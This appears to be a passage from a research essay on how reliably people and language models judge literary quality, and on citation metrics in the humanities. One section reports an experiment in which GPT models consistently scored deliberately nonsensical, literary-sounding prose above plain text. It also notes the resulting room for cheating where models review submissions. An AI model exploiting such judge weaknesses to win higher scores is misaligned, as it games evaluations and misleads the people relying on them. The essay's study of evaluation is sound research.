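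Professional writers agree less about more accomplished fiction. In a 2024 experiment that Marco and colleagues reanalysed, creative writing professors, literary agents and trained authors judged 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. Three experts read each story and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about its craft. Spangher and colleagues report kappas of .27 to .39. Central tendency cannot explain these low figures because yes-or-no questions have no middle option.

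Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programmes in creative writing, and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The writers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models were given only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passage 62% of the time after the researchers had trained models on each author's complete works. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a similar contest, in which 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing agreed with a kappa of .58 on which passage was closer to the author's style and .41 on which was better written. Among general readers, the kappas were .10 and .08. The trained readers' higher agreement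 on style makes sense, since they could compare a passage with the author's real work but had no similar reference for judging which was better written.

Spangher and colleagues also looked for studies of human agreement on about 1,200 criteria that language models can already explain to one another, or may soon be able to. They found studies for 679 of these criteria. Agreement was high for 4% of the 679, moderate for 43% and low for 53%. These percentages call for some caution because more than a third of the low results come from the experiment with 48 stories, and most of the studies measured something only loosely related to the criterion. Agreement is also low in academic peer review, where the average ICC was .34 and the average kappa .17 across 48 studies.

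Agreement also varies with the text. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts agreed more about two very short stories by an experienced author than about two by a beginner. Four stories are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that experts may not always disagree most about the best work.

### How many raters are enough?

Low agreement between individuals need not make their average unreliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when one rater has a reliability of r:

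reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.3, nine raters reach 2.7/3.4, or 0.79, and ten reach 3.0/3.7, or 0.81. A developer who wants 0.8 therefore needs ten.

| Raters per text | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Real ratings follow the formula closely. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated AI replies from 1 to 100, some as text and some as speech. A single rater had an ICC of .24 for text and .31 for speech, and the average of about nine raters reached .74 and .81. Literary ratings can need larger panels. In *CLIN* (2026), the average of five raters judging the creativity of short Persian literary texts had an ICC of .49. By the same formula, one rater would have an ICC of about .16, and a reliability of .8 would take roughly 21 raters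 per text.

The same arithmetic makes the 1961 essay study less discouraging. With a typical correlation of .31 between two readers, the average of all 53 readers' scores would have a reliability of about .96, so another 53 readers from the same professions would probably have ranked the papers in nearly the same order.

### A reliable average of the wrong thing

Reliability means that a new panel of similar raters would produce much the same average. Whether that average measures literary merit is a separate question, one of construct validity. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from rater to rater, but not the errors that all the raters share.

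Suppose 15% of the variation in one rater's scores comes from merit, 15% from a shared preference for long stories, and 70% from individual error. Two raters' scores will correlate at 0.3, because the raters share both the sense of merit and the preference for length. Averaging the scores of ten raters cuts the error from 70 parts to 7 and raises the reliability to 0.81, but merit accounts for only 15 of the remaining 37 parts, or about 41% of the variation in the average. With an infinite panel, the reliability would be perfect and merit would still account for only half of the variation.

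Broukhim and colleagues found that longer replies got higher ratings. Some of the longer replies may have been better, so this alone doesn't prove that raters were biased towards length. A developer could test for that bias by padding a story without improving it and asking new raters to score both versions. Sunkavalli found that asking a model judge to mark an essay repeatedly made the average score more stable but no more accurate.

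Changing the wording of a question can produce two reliable averages that measure different things. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) showed 100 abstract paintings to 95 women. They asked half the women how much they liked each painting and the other half how much people in general would like it. Each group's average had a reliability of .92. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, their averages should have correlated almost as strongly, but the correlation was .64. For ratings of men's faces, the correlation was .98. A rater asked only for "quality" could answer either of these questions, or a third that Kant distinguished from liking a poem, which is whether others ought to admire it.

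Raters are sometimes unsure what they were judging. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, writers who learned that they had preferred an AI's passage began to question their criteria, and some came to think that the value of writing lies in its process and intention rather than in the quality of the prose. If they are right, a blind comparison leaves out part of what "good writing" means. But they may only be rationalising an embarrassing choice, in which case the blind verdict was the better measure, and adding more raters would not settle which is true.

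Amabile's technique avoids the difficulty by treating expert agreement as the evidence of creativity. Agreement therefore cannot also serve as independent evidence that the experts are right. If a whole generation of critics shared a prejudice, their ratings would easily pass the test. Defenders of the technique can reply that prize committees do much the same and that nobody has a better measure.

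### Error or taste?

When two raters disagree, a developer can treat the difference as error and average the scores, or treat it as a real difference in taste that an average would misrepresent. The developer can't tell which it is from one set of scores. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or personal preference, without separating the two.

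Asking people to rate the same work twice can separate private taste from error. The women in Leder and colleagues' experiment rated abstract paintings again a week later. Each woman's two sets of ratings correlated at .71 on average, whereas the ratings of two different women correlated at only about .2. Among the women who had rated by their own taste, shared preferences for particular paintings explained 16% of the variation in ratings, individual preferences for particular paintings 47%, how generously each woman rated overall 13%, and error 23%. Leaving out generosity and error, individual preferences explained about 74% of the remaining variation, compared with 36% for faces.

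The less consistently people rate the same thing twice, the less they can also agree with others. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters' scores for how masculine or feminine a face looked had a correlation of .87 with their own earlier scores and .79 with other people's, so private taste could account for little of the variation. The gap was wider for how dominant a face looked, at .62 and .37. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, people were less consistent with themselves, at .49, but private taste still accounted for 59% to 75% of the stable variation, depending on the kind of singing or speech.

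None of these experiments used literature, and abstract paintings are probably an extreme case because they have no plot or argument to judge. For AI-written text, the evidence suggests a larger role for rater error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and chose the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Their "slightly better" verdicts were the least stable. The figure is rough because there were so few raters and comparisons, but people who contradict themselves this often would disagree with one another even if their tastes were identical.

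If raters fell into stable groups, that would be further evidence that their disagreements reflect taste, since random errors wouldn't produce such groups. Diederich and colleagues found five "schools of thought" among their 53 readers. Torgerson and Green found three weak groups, but conceded that these might be due to chance. Marco and colleagues modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections containing 1,471 stories, using 17 features such as sentence length and variety of themes. The readers fell into two groups, one mostly general readers and the other mostly experts.

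That result is weaker than it looks because the general readers and the experts came from different collections, with different stories and rating scales. Some of the difference between the groups may come from what they read. A better test would have both groups judge the same stories. Even readers who give the same score may have different tastes. *Different routes to liking* shows that some readers come to like a story through sadness or amusement, and others through interest.

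A stable difference between raters can also come from misunderstanding rather than taste. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of 332 viewers in which people's politics affected whether they took the comedian Stephen Colbert's satire as sincere. Those who took it as sincere might well do so again a week later, so they would form a consistent group even though they had misunderstood it. If the two readers who gave the strange story a 1 do so again next week, a developer can rule out carelessness. To find out whether they dislike the story or have misread it, someone has to ask them why.

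## Experts, general readers and language models as judges

Some readers mark a text down because they have not understood it, and on a panel of general readers they may be the majority. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared fifty poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, with fifty imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. Porter and Machery asked it for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept its first five attempts, regardless of quality. In one experiment, people identified the real poems slightly less often than chance. In the other, according to a press release from Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who did not know whether a person or an AI had written the poems rated the imitations higher.

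Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, notes that 90.4% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and that two thirds did not know the poet they were given at all. Porter and Machery suggest that participants rated the imitations higher because they were easier to read. When explaining their guesses, participants wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems, apparently mistaking difficulty for a machine's error. If this explanation is right, scores for "profound" partly measured ease of reading. Participants with more experience of poetry did no better at guessing, but the sample included so few regular readers that this is weak evidence about experts.

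Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found almost nothing original in the imitations. ChatGPT copied one from Chaucer, and 42 of the other 49 are in four-line stanzas. Davis's rule is that ChatGPT wrote any poem that is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies roughly 88% of the poems of either kind. Davis devised it after seeing them, which inflates its score, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology. So the poems were fairly easy to tell apart, even if they were "indistinguishable" to these readers.

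Davis accepts that people liked the imitations more. Davis calls a real Whitman poem incomparably better than its imitation, but thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the "cheery, shallow" imitation. These views are consistent if liking a poem is different from judging its merit, in which case the quality ratings recorded how much people liked the poems. Davis also suspects that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker might have fared better, so the results may reflect how difficult the poems were as much as whether a human or an AI wrote them.

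Readers of short fiction show a similar preference. In the first study in *Bot or not*, by a team at Villanova University, 1,498 adults read either a human story or an AI story. Those given the AI story rated it as better and more absorbing than the others rated the human story. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result from a blind test on his blog, as PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported. The test used eight stories of about 350 words each, and award-winning authors wrote the human ones. With only eight stories, one or two weak human entries could decide the outcome, however many people voted.

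Buyers may be more demanding than raters. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which found that those with signs of AI sold less than human-written ones. But sales also depend on covers, advertising and an author's following, so they are no better than ratings as a measure of literary quality.

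### Trained readers before and after fine-tuning

Experts can be much harsher on AI. In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), three critics and scholars used a scale of 0 to 3 to score 60 Spanish texts by the novelist Patricio Pron and 60 by GPT-4. GPT-4 got mostly 0s and 1s, while Pron got mostly 2s and 3s. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's average. The study compared a single accomplished novelist with a model that is now old.

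Chakrabarty and Dhillon's trained writers also preferred human passages, until the researchers fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on each author's complete works. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* adds a comparison with college-educated general readers. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, and general readers did so by a wider margin for both quality and closeness to the author's style.

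Fine-tuning may have won over the trained readers by improving the writing, or by removing the habits that let them recognise a machine's work and mark it down. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning removed most of the detectable signs. A test isn't blind if readers can identify the author from the prose, even when the name is hidden. Researchers could learn more by asking each reader to guess who wrote a passage, then looking at the verdicts of those who guessed wrong.

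A developer who can't afford experts could get reliable ratings from a larger panel of general readers, but where the two groups' tastes differ, the ratings will reflect those of the general readers. The kappas for quality were .41 among trained readers and .08 among general readers. If these stand in for the reliability of a single rater, then by the Spearman-Brown formula a reliability of .8 requires about 6 trained readers or 46 general readers.

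### The author's name

In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards reported students' comments on thirteen poems they had read without knowing who wrote them. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the results, in which some students praised a piece of bombast by Alfred Noyes and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Donne's reputation was then at its height, and Orwell had no doubt that his name alone would have made most of the students revere the poem.

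Later experiments have kept the text the same and changed who is named as the author. When Porter and Machery told people that a poem was by AI, they rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who believed that a human had written it, regardless of the real author. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes the same effect for stories. The Villanova readers also gave higher ratings when they thought the author was human. If the two effects in that study add up, the highest ratings went to an AI story that readers believed was by a person. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) concluded that people "might be pretty happy with bot-generated prose", though these experiments suggest they would be less happy if they were told that AI wrote it.

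In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how authors' names affect the judgements of people and of language models, using the same texts for both. They took Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in 30 of those styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two versions better fitted a named style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". This is a narrower question than which version is better. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names and some saw the names swapped.

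| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No names | True names | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Model judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the true names shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did. Some of this could reflect respect for Queneau in particular, since the labels named him. Haverals and Martin found much the same bias when they repeated the test on models with plainer labels, and even when they compared "an award-winning AI" with an unnamed human. They don't report repeating the test with people, so Queneau's fame may still explain part of the shift in people's choices.

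Queneau invented these exercises, so his name is some evidence that a passage does what its title promises. But his name doesn't justify choosing GPT-4's lipogram, which must avoid the letter *e* and contains nine of them. Model judges chose it 29% of the time under its true label and 64% under Queneau's name, and one that chose it praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often under Queneau's name (18%) than under its true label (39%). Only about thirty people saw it under each label, but most of them seem to have noticed the mistakes.

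The models' reasons changed along with their choices. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's versions with ones they and the other models had written, and gave a short reason after each choice. Swapping the names reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. When a model argued both times about whether a text obeyed its rule, the argument switched to favoring the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. Model explanations credited Barbara Wright's translation of the Cockney exercise with a "deep commitment" to the accent under its true label, but called it "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written. A developer therefore can't check a model judge's verdict just by reading its explanation. But these models gave their reasons after choosing, so the result may not apply to a generative reward model, which reasons first.

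During training, a model judge usually compares two unlabelled texts by the same model, so a prejudice against AI labels would have little effect. A preference for the way models write could do more harm, because it doesn't depend on labels. In the second study, when no names were shown, the models had only a slight preference for the AI version over Queneau's, choosing it 54.5% of the time. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports a clearer preference in GPT-4o, which tended to score texts by models above texts by people and in one instance gave scores that correlated negatively with the human ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people much better, and the researchers made it their judge, a choice they could make only because they had human ratings to compare the models with.

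### Rating nonsense out of ten

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether a model judge would mistake literary-sounding words for good writing. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report published in The Star, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then altered them step by step, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, until almost nothing made sense. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

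Heilig had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality, repeating the tests many times. The models consistently scored the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument also sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their rating of the argument.

The plain text is a weak baseline because it isn't good writing either. An editor might give it a 2 and the nonsense a 3 for at least attempting something. A better test would compare the nonsense with plain prose that readers admire, such as a page of Hemingway, and have human raters score both. But the weak baseline doesn't explain why the models rated the extreme version highly in its own right.

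Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards noticed GPT describing some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment". Heilig suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. The model may instead have been exposed to the published account. Either way, recognising those phrases wouldn't protect it from new ones.

Henry Shevlin, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told AFP that nonsense can short-circuit a model's judgement, but he was not convinced that people are very different. The praise that Richards's students gave Noyes supports Shevlin's doubt. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) provides more ambiguous support. Its Czech readers thought that modern poems by people made about as little sense as deliberate nonsense verse, with average ratings of 1.61 and 1.71. But they rated the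 nonsense as less serious, and missing the sense in a real poem is a different mistake from admiring a text that has none.

A mistake matters more in a model judge than in a human one, even if both make it equally often. Five people will probably be fooled by different pieces of nonsense, so averaging their scores reduces the effect of each person's mistake. A single model judge can repeat one mistake across every text it scores, and Heilig warns that later models could inherit it when developers use models to judge one another's work. Shevlin also sees an opportunity for cheating wherever people seldom check the results, such as at academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

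### Whether the model recognised the book

A model judge may also score a text highly because the text is famous. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 thirty texts, ranging from the openings of *Beloved* and *Mrs Dalloway* to anonymous forum posts, and analysed the reasoning it wrote before scoring them. Moëll found a fairly consistent theory of quality in that reasoning, in which deliberate craft counts for more than correctness. Clear, accurate news writing scored about 6 out of 10, and the five novels scored between 8 and 10.

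The model named the author or the work in six of the thirty cases, four novels and two pieces of journalism. The four novels it named averaged 9.5, while the fifth, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. One unrecognised novel is very little evidence, so Moëll wrote imitations of the five novelists on new subjects. Over five runs, the imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. Moëll admits that a researcher's imitation of Toni Morrison is presumably worse than Morrison's own writing, so the gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

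Moëll then damaged five famous passages in various ways and had the model score them again.

| Damage to the passage | Average loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Commoner words | 0.4 |
| Imagery removed | 0.6 |
| Rhythm flattened | 2.0 |
| Neutral voice | 2.3 |
| Sentences simplified and broken up | 2.8 |
| All of these together | 5.6 |

DeepSeek R1's lower marks for the damaged versions are decent evidence that it responds to the prose, since a model that scored fame alone would have given them high marks too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because heavy damage also makes a passage harder to recognise. Moëll's worst version of *Beloved*, for example, begins "The house was bad", which could come from many other books.

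The score fell least, by only about half a point, when Moëll changed Morrison's "124 was spiteful" to "124 was mean" and made similar changes to the rest of the passage. Sibley's shrewd observer without taste would make this kind of mistake, overlooking a small change that spoils a sentence. Yet the model often praised precise word choice in its reasoning, so its stated criteria don't quite match its scoring. Moëll had no human ratings of the damaged passages, and many people might have minded the change just as little. To rule out recognition altogether, a researcher would need first-rate writing that the model had never seen.

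### Prizes for work written with AI

Prize juries read new work and have started to choose some that writers made with AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists such cases and separates those where AI use is established from those where it is only suspected.

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award allows AI. For the 2026 award, the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-created, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI in some way. Four winners is a very small sample, and "used AI" covers many kinds of use. AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease in *Genome Tower*, which won the top prize. For *Erinnerung*, ChatGPT produced initial material that the author corrected and extended. An earlier winner, Kamome Ashizawa, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. AI mostly wrote 100 of them, but Ashizawa wrote most of the one that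 won in 2022.

The closest thing to a blind trial took place in China in 2023. Shen Yang used 66 rounds of prompting to have AI produce the title, prose, illustrations and pen name for *The Land of Machine Memories*, which was entered in a regional contest whose organiser did not tell the judges that AI had made it. The story was one of 18 that won second prize, and the contest gave awards to 90 of roughly 200 entries, so the judges thought it better than most but not exceptional.

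A Japanese web novel did better in 2025, when it won both the grand prize and the readers' award in the publisher AlphaPolis's fantasy contest. Its author said that AI had made most of it, and AlphaPolis cancelled the printed book and changed its rules. The text was the same one that had won, so its quality wasn't the reason for the cancellation. The judges needed to know how the author worked only if the prize was for an achievement rather than for a text. *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won the Akutagawa Prize in 2024, is a much weaker example than either of these, because Rie Kudan said ChatGPT wrote only about one page of its 143.

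Other cases remain in dispute. *C'était ça ou mourir* won the Prix du Roman Fnac in 2026, and its publisher, Boréal, later dropped the author after an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in the working files. Boréal said it did not know how much AI the author had used, and the author had denied that a machine wrote any sentence. An AI detector flagged almost all of the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. Its author also denies using AI, and the prize had announced no finding by 21 October. Such a flag justifies an investigation but does not prove AI use. Given the 3% detection rate for fine-tuned passages, a clean result does not prove human authorship either.

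The magazine *Granta* faced similar suspicions about a story that had won an award from the Commonwealth Foundation. According to *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, the magazine asked Claude about the story, and Claude answered that AI was "almost certainly" involved. The essay argues that the story is full of nonsensical metaphors, which people write too, and questions why it won an award for "lyrical precision". If that criticism is fair, then whoever wrote the story, the jury made the same mistake that Heilig found in GPT.

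## Research metrics in the humanities and their effects

Universities were scoring scholarship long before AI developers began scoring stories. The United Kingdom began grading its universities' research in 1986, and hiring and promotion committees in many countries count publications and citations. This is probably the longest-running example of rewarding people for scores used as a proxy for insight, and humanities scholars have complained about it throughout.

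### Citation counts and the h-index

A citation count is the number of later works that refer to a given work. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, which summarizes a scholar's whole career in one number. It is the largest number h for which the scholar has h publications with at least h citations each. A scholar whose five papers have 40, 12, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations each but not all five have at least 5.

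An h-index can't exceed the number of works someone has published. Three monographs that every specialist cites for thirty years give an h-index of 3, while ten articles with ten citations each give 10. The measure suits physics better than history, where one good book can take a decade. The main citation databases also cover journals far better than books, so a German study of Kleist that other German books discuss at length may appear to have no citations. Citations also accumulate too slowly to guide hiring. The bibliometrician Wolfgang Glänzel concluded in 1996 that three years of citations were too few to judge work in the social sciences and humanities, and that evaluators would have to wait almost ten.

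Scholars also cite work to disagree with it. Shakespeare scholars still mention Edward Vining's 1881 book arguing that Hamlet was secretly a woman, though rarely because they agree with it. In *Research Assessment in the Humanities*, Ochsner, Hug and Daniel (2016) quote the bibliometrician Henk Moed, who thought it extremely difficult to capture what citations measure in a single concept. The literature scholar Remigius Bunia has raised the possibility that literary scholars seldom use, and perhaps seldom read, their colleagues' work. A better citation database would not solve that problem, if it exists.

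### What humanities scholars call good research

To find out what metrics for humanities research should measure, Ochsner and colleagues began by interviewing 21 scholars in Basel and Zurich. Asking people to define quality seldom works well, so each scholar was given pairs from a set of 17 items, such as an outstanding piece of research and a colleague they thought little of, and described them in their own words. The scholar then scored all 17 items on each description. Statistical analysis of the scores showed which descriptions separated good research from bad.

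The scholars distinguished "modern" research, which is international, cooperative and interdisciplinary, from "traditional" research, in which one person works alone within a discipline. They saw good and bad work of both kinds, so evaluators who reward cooperation or interdisciplinarity are rewarding a style of research rather than its quality. The scholars also distinguished innovation that proceeds in small steps and tends to succeed from innovation that overturns a field. They associated the second kind with the "misunderstood luminary", whose work has not yet succeeded and would be missed by a citation count.

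The team next surveyed 664 scholars of German literature, English literature and art history, of whom 30% replied. The respondents rated 70 aspects of 19 criteria from 1 to 6. An aspect reached consensus if at least half of a field's respondents rated it 5 or 6 and no more than a tenth rated it 3 or lower. Eleven criteria reached consensus in all three fields, among them originality, rigour, erudition, passion and fostering cultural memory. Productivity and impact on society, which evaluators often use, did not reach consensus in any field.

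A field counted as agreeing on a criterion even if its scholars agreed on only one aspect of it. "Connection to other research" met this standard in every field, but the English scholars agreed only on building on current research and recovering neglected work, and the art historians only on joining current debates. Michèle Lamont and Joshua Guetzkow found a similar problem with originality, described in another chapter of the same book. They asked members of funding panels what made a proposal original. A new approach, such as a feminist reading of Camus, accounted for 33% of the humanities scholars' answers and 18% of the social scientists'. A new method accounted for 4% and 27%, respectively. The two groups would therefore be judging different things if they used a rubric that awards points for "originality".

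Ochsner and colleagues then looked for countable indicators of each agreed aspect. They asked the scholars whether these indicators would give expert reviewers useful information.

| | German literature | English literature | Art history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspects of quality that reached consensus | 51% | 41% | 44% |
| Agreed aspects with any indicator | 53% | 52% | 48% |
| Indicator groups that reached consensus | 12% | 1% | 22% |
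| Respondents who rejected judging their work on these numbers alone | 88% | 66% | 89% |

Only 20% replied to this last round, even after the team extended the deadline, so the percentages are rough. Scholars who dislike metrics may have been either less or more likely to reply than others. Still, about half of what these scholars agreed on had no indicator, and a better formula for combining the existing indicators could not measure it.

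### Commensuration, Goodhart's law and value capture

One indicator on the list was the number of sources a publication uses, as a sign of how widely its author has worked with them. That seems reasonable as long as nobody's pay depends on how many sources they use.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens gave the classic account of commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a common metric, in 1998. Suppose a committee has to choose between the editor of a medieval letter collection and a theorist of the novel. Without numbers, its members must read both and argue about what each achieves. If the editor has 60 citations and the theorist has 90, the committee can compare them in a second, even if their achievements are incommensurable, and so can a dean who has read neither. This saves work and lets outsiders check the decision. It also changes what the committee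 notices, because anything the number omits now looks like a distraction or special pleading.

When people act on a metric, those it measures have a reason to change their scores. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea its best-known wording in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

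Suppose learned books cite about 200 sources and superficial ones about 80. Counting sources distinguishes them well as long as authors have no other reason to add more. If a university then pays for sources, a superficial author can add 120 in a week, which is much quicker than becoming learned. Soon every book has 200, and the count no longer distinguishes them. Strathern's claim that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target is a little too strong, though, because whether this happens depends on how easily people can raise the number without improving the work. A test of translating unseen Greek remains a good measure even as a target, since almost the only way to do better is to learn Greek, but the humanities have few measures like that.

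The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version begins to guide their reasoning. For example, a scholar who set out to understand Milton comes to want a higher h-index, and no longer notices the difference. This change is deeper than padding a bibliography to raise a metric, because an author who does that may still know what a learned book is, and can stop if the university drops the metric. A scholar whose values have been captured may keep pursuing the metric even then. Value capture is difficult to detect because such a scholar may not complain about the metric.

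### Which effects researchers have documented

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Australia, where the government tied part of university funding to the number of publications. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that output had risen, most quickly in lower-impact journals. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case and disputed that the quality of Australian research had suffered, so the harm is less well established than the rise in output.

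In Italy, a reform around 2010 made citation scores count towards promotion in the sciences. Alberto Baccini and colleagues found in 2019 that Italian researchers' citations came increasingly from within Italy, more so than in comparable countries. They attribute this to self-citation and to colleagues citing one another. The timing is consistent with this explanation, although a study of whole countries can't show what individual authors intended. Neither the Australian nor the Italian evidence is mainly about the humanities.

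Meredith Niles and colleagues (2020) asked university teachers how they chose where to publish. Respondents tended to say that they cared about reaching readers, and that their colleagues cared more than they did about prestige and metrics. If these answers are honest, metrics had not captured the respondents' own values, but respondents believed that their colleagues' values had changed. That belief could still lead a junior scholar to choose the prestigious journal. However, people like to think they are less vain than their colleagues, so the survey is weak evidence against value capture.

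Most of the harms that humanities scholars attribute to research metrics are unproven. When the European Science Foundation drew up a list of humanities journals, nearly 50 journal editors warned in a protest letter that using it as a metric would leave fewer journals and less diversity. Others predict that scholars will avoid long books, marginal subjects and unfashionable ideas. The incentives make these harms plausible, but such warnings don't show that they have happened. Scholars could also avoid long books for other reasons, such as short contracts.

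### The case for metrics

The usual alternative to metrics is peer review, in which other specialists read the work. But reviewers agree with each other only slightly more than the essay readers of 1961 did, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of three reviewers would have a reliability of only about .61. A scholar whose promotion depends on three reviewers could reasonably ask for a more reliable measure.

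Sex and personal connections can also bias reviewers' marks. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold compared the competence marks that Sweden's Medical Research Council had given applicants with the applicants' publication records. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same mark, and applicants with ties to a committee member got higher marks than their records predicted. The comparison was possible only because Wennerås and Wold could count publications and citations. Favouritism affects those counts too, because well-connected authors get cited more, but a candidate can at least see the number and dispute it.

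Metrics sometimes agree with expert judgment. *The Metric Tide*, an influential 2015 British review, found low agreement between metrics and the verdicts of expert panels in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the country's national research assessment. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018) argues that the comparison should be between institutions rather than individual publications, and should allow for the uncertainty of peer review. When compared this way, metrics agreed quite well with the panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

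This argument is sound for dividing money among universities. A brilliant paper may go unnoticed or a poor one may become notorious, but much of this luck cancels out over hundreds of papers. The argument doesn't carry over to training a language model, where the reward has to assess each text separately. It also doesn't apply to literary studies, which is not among the fields where the agreement was good.

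### Reforms and whether they worked

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA, 2012) asks institutions to stop using a journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to its recent articles, as a measure of any single article. The Leiden Manifesto (2015) sets out ten principles, the first of which is that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), founded in 2022, commit to assessing research mainly by qualitative judgement.

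HuMetricsHSS, an initiative for the humanities and social sciences, helps departments agree on what they value and then reward the activities that express those values, including mentoring and careful reviewing, which have little effect on citation counts. Michigan State University's College of Arts and Letters has taken a similar approach, in which scholars and their supervisors discuss goals and values as part of the promotion process. This approach directly addresses the complaint that metrics ignore what scholars care about, but it makes departments harder to compare, and easy comparison was one of the main reasons administrators wanted metrics.

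There is little evidence that any of these reforms changed decisions, and signing a declaration takes a university little effort. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts gives a positive account of European hiring committees that asked each applicant for three papers and read them. Some members still counted publications, but a reminder that the institution had signed DORA soon embarrassed them into silence, though they may have kept counting privately. This is one person's experience, and it was mixed. Every committee Huiberts sat on used the three-paper format, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

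### Language models that score research

Language models offer a cheap substitute for citation counts and human reviewers. According to *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), many models can rank journal articles in an order that correlates positively with expert scores, most strongly in the health and physical sciences and most weakly in the arts and humanities. Users have to ask the model for a score several times and average the results, and even then they should use only the ranking, because the scores themselves are inaccurate.

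These studies also lack the real scores of individual articles, because the REF does not release them. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) explains that researchers instead assign each article the average score of the department that submitted it, so a department's best and worst articles get the same mark. If the model has no bias, a higher correlation with these averages still indicates a higher correlation with the real scores. But a model that merely recognised the kind of topic that rich departments study would also achieve a high correlation.

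In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to teach AI to judge research. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million on arXiv, an online archive used mostly by scientists and mathematicians. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had clearly more citations. The researchers trained a generative reward model to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the paper with more citations. The model got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

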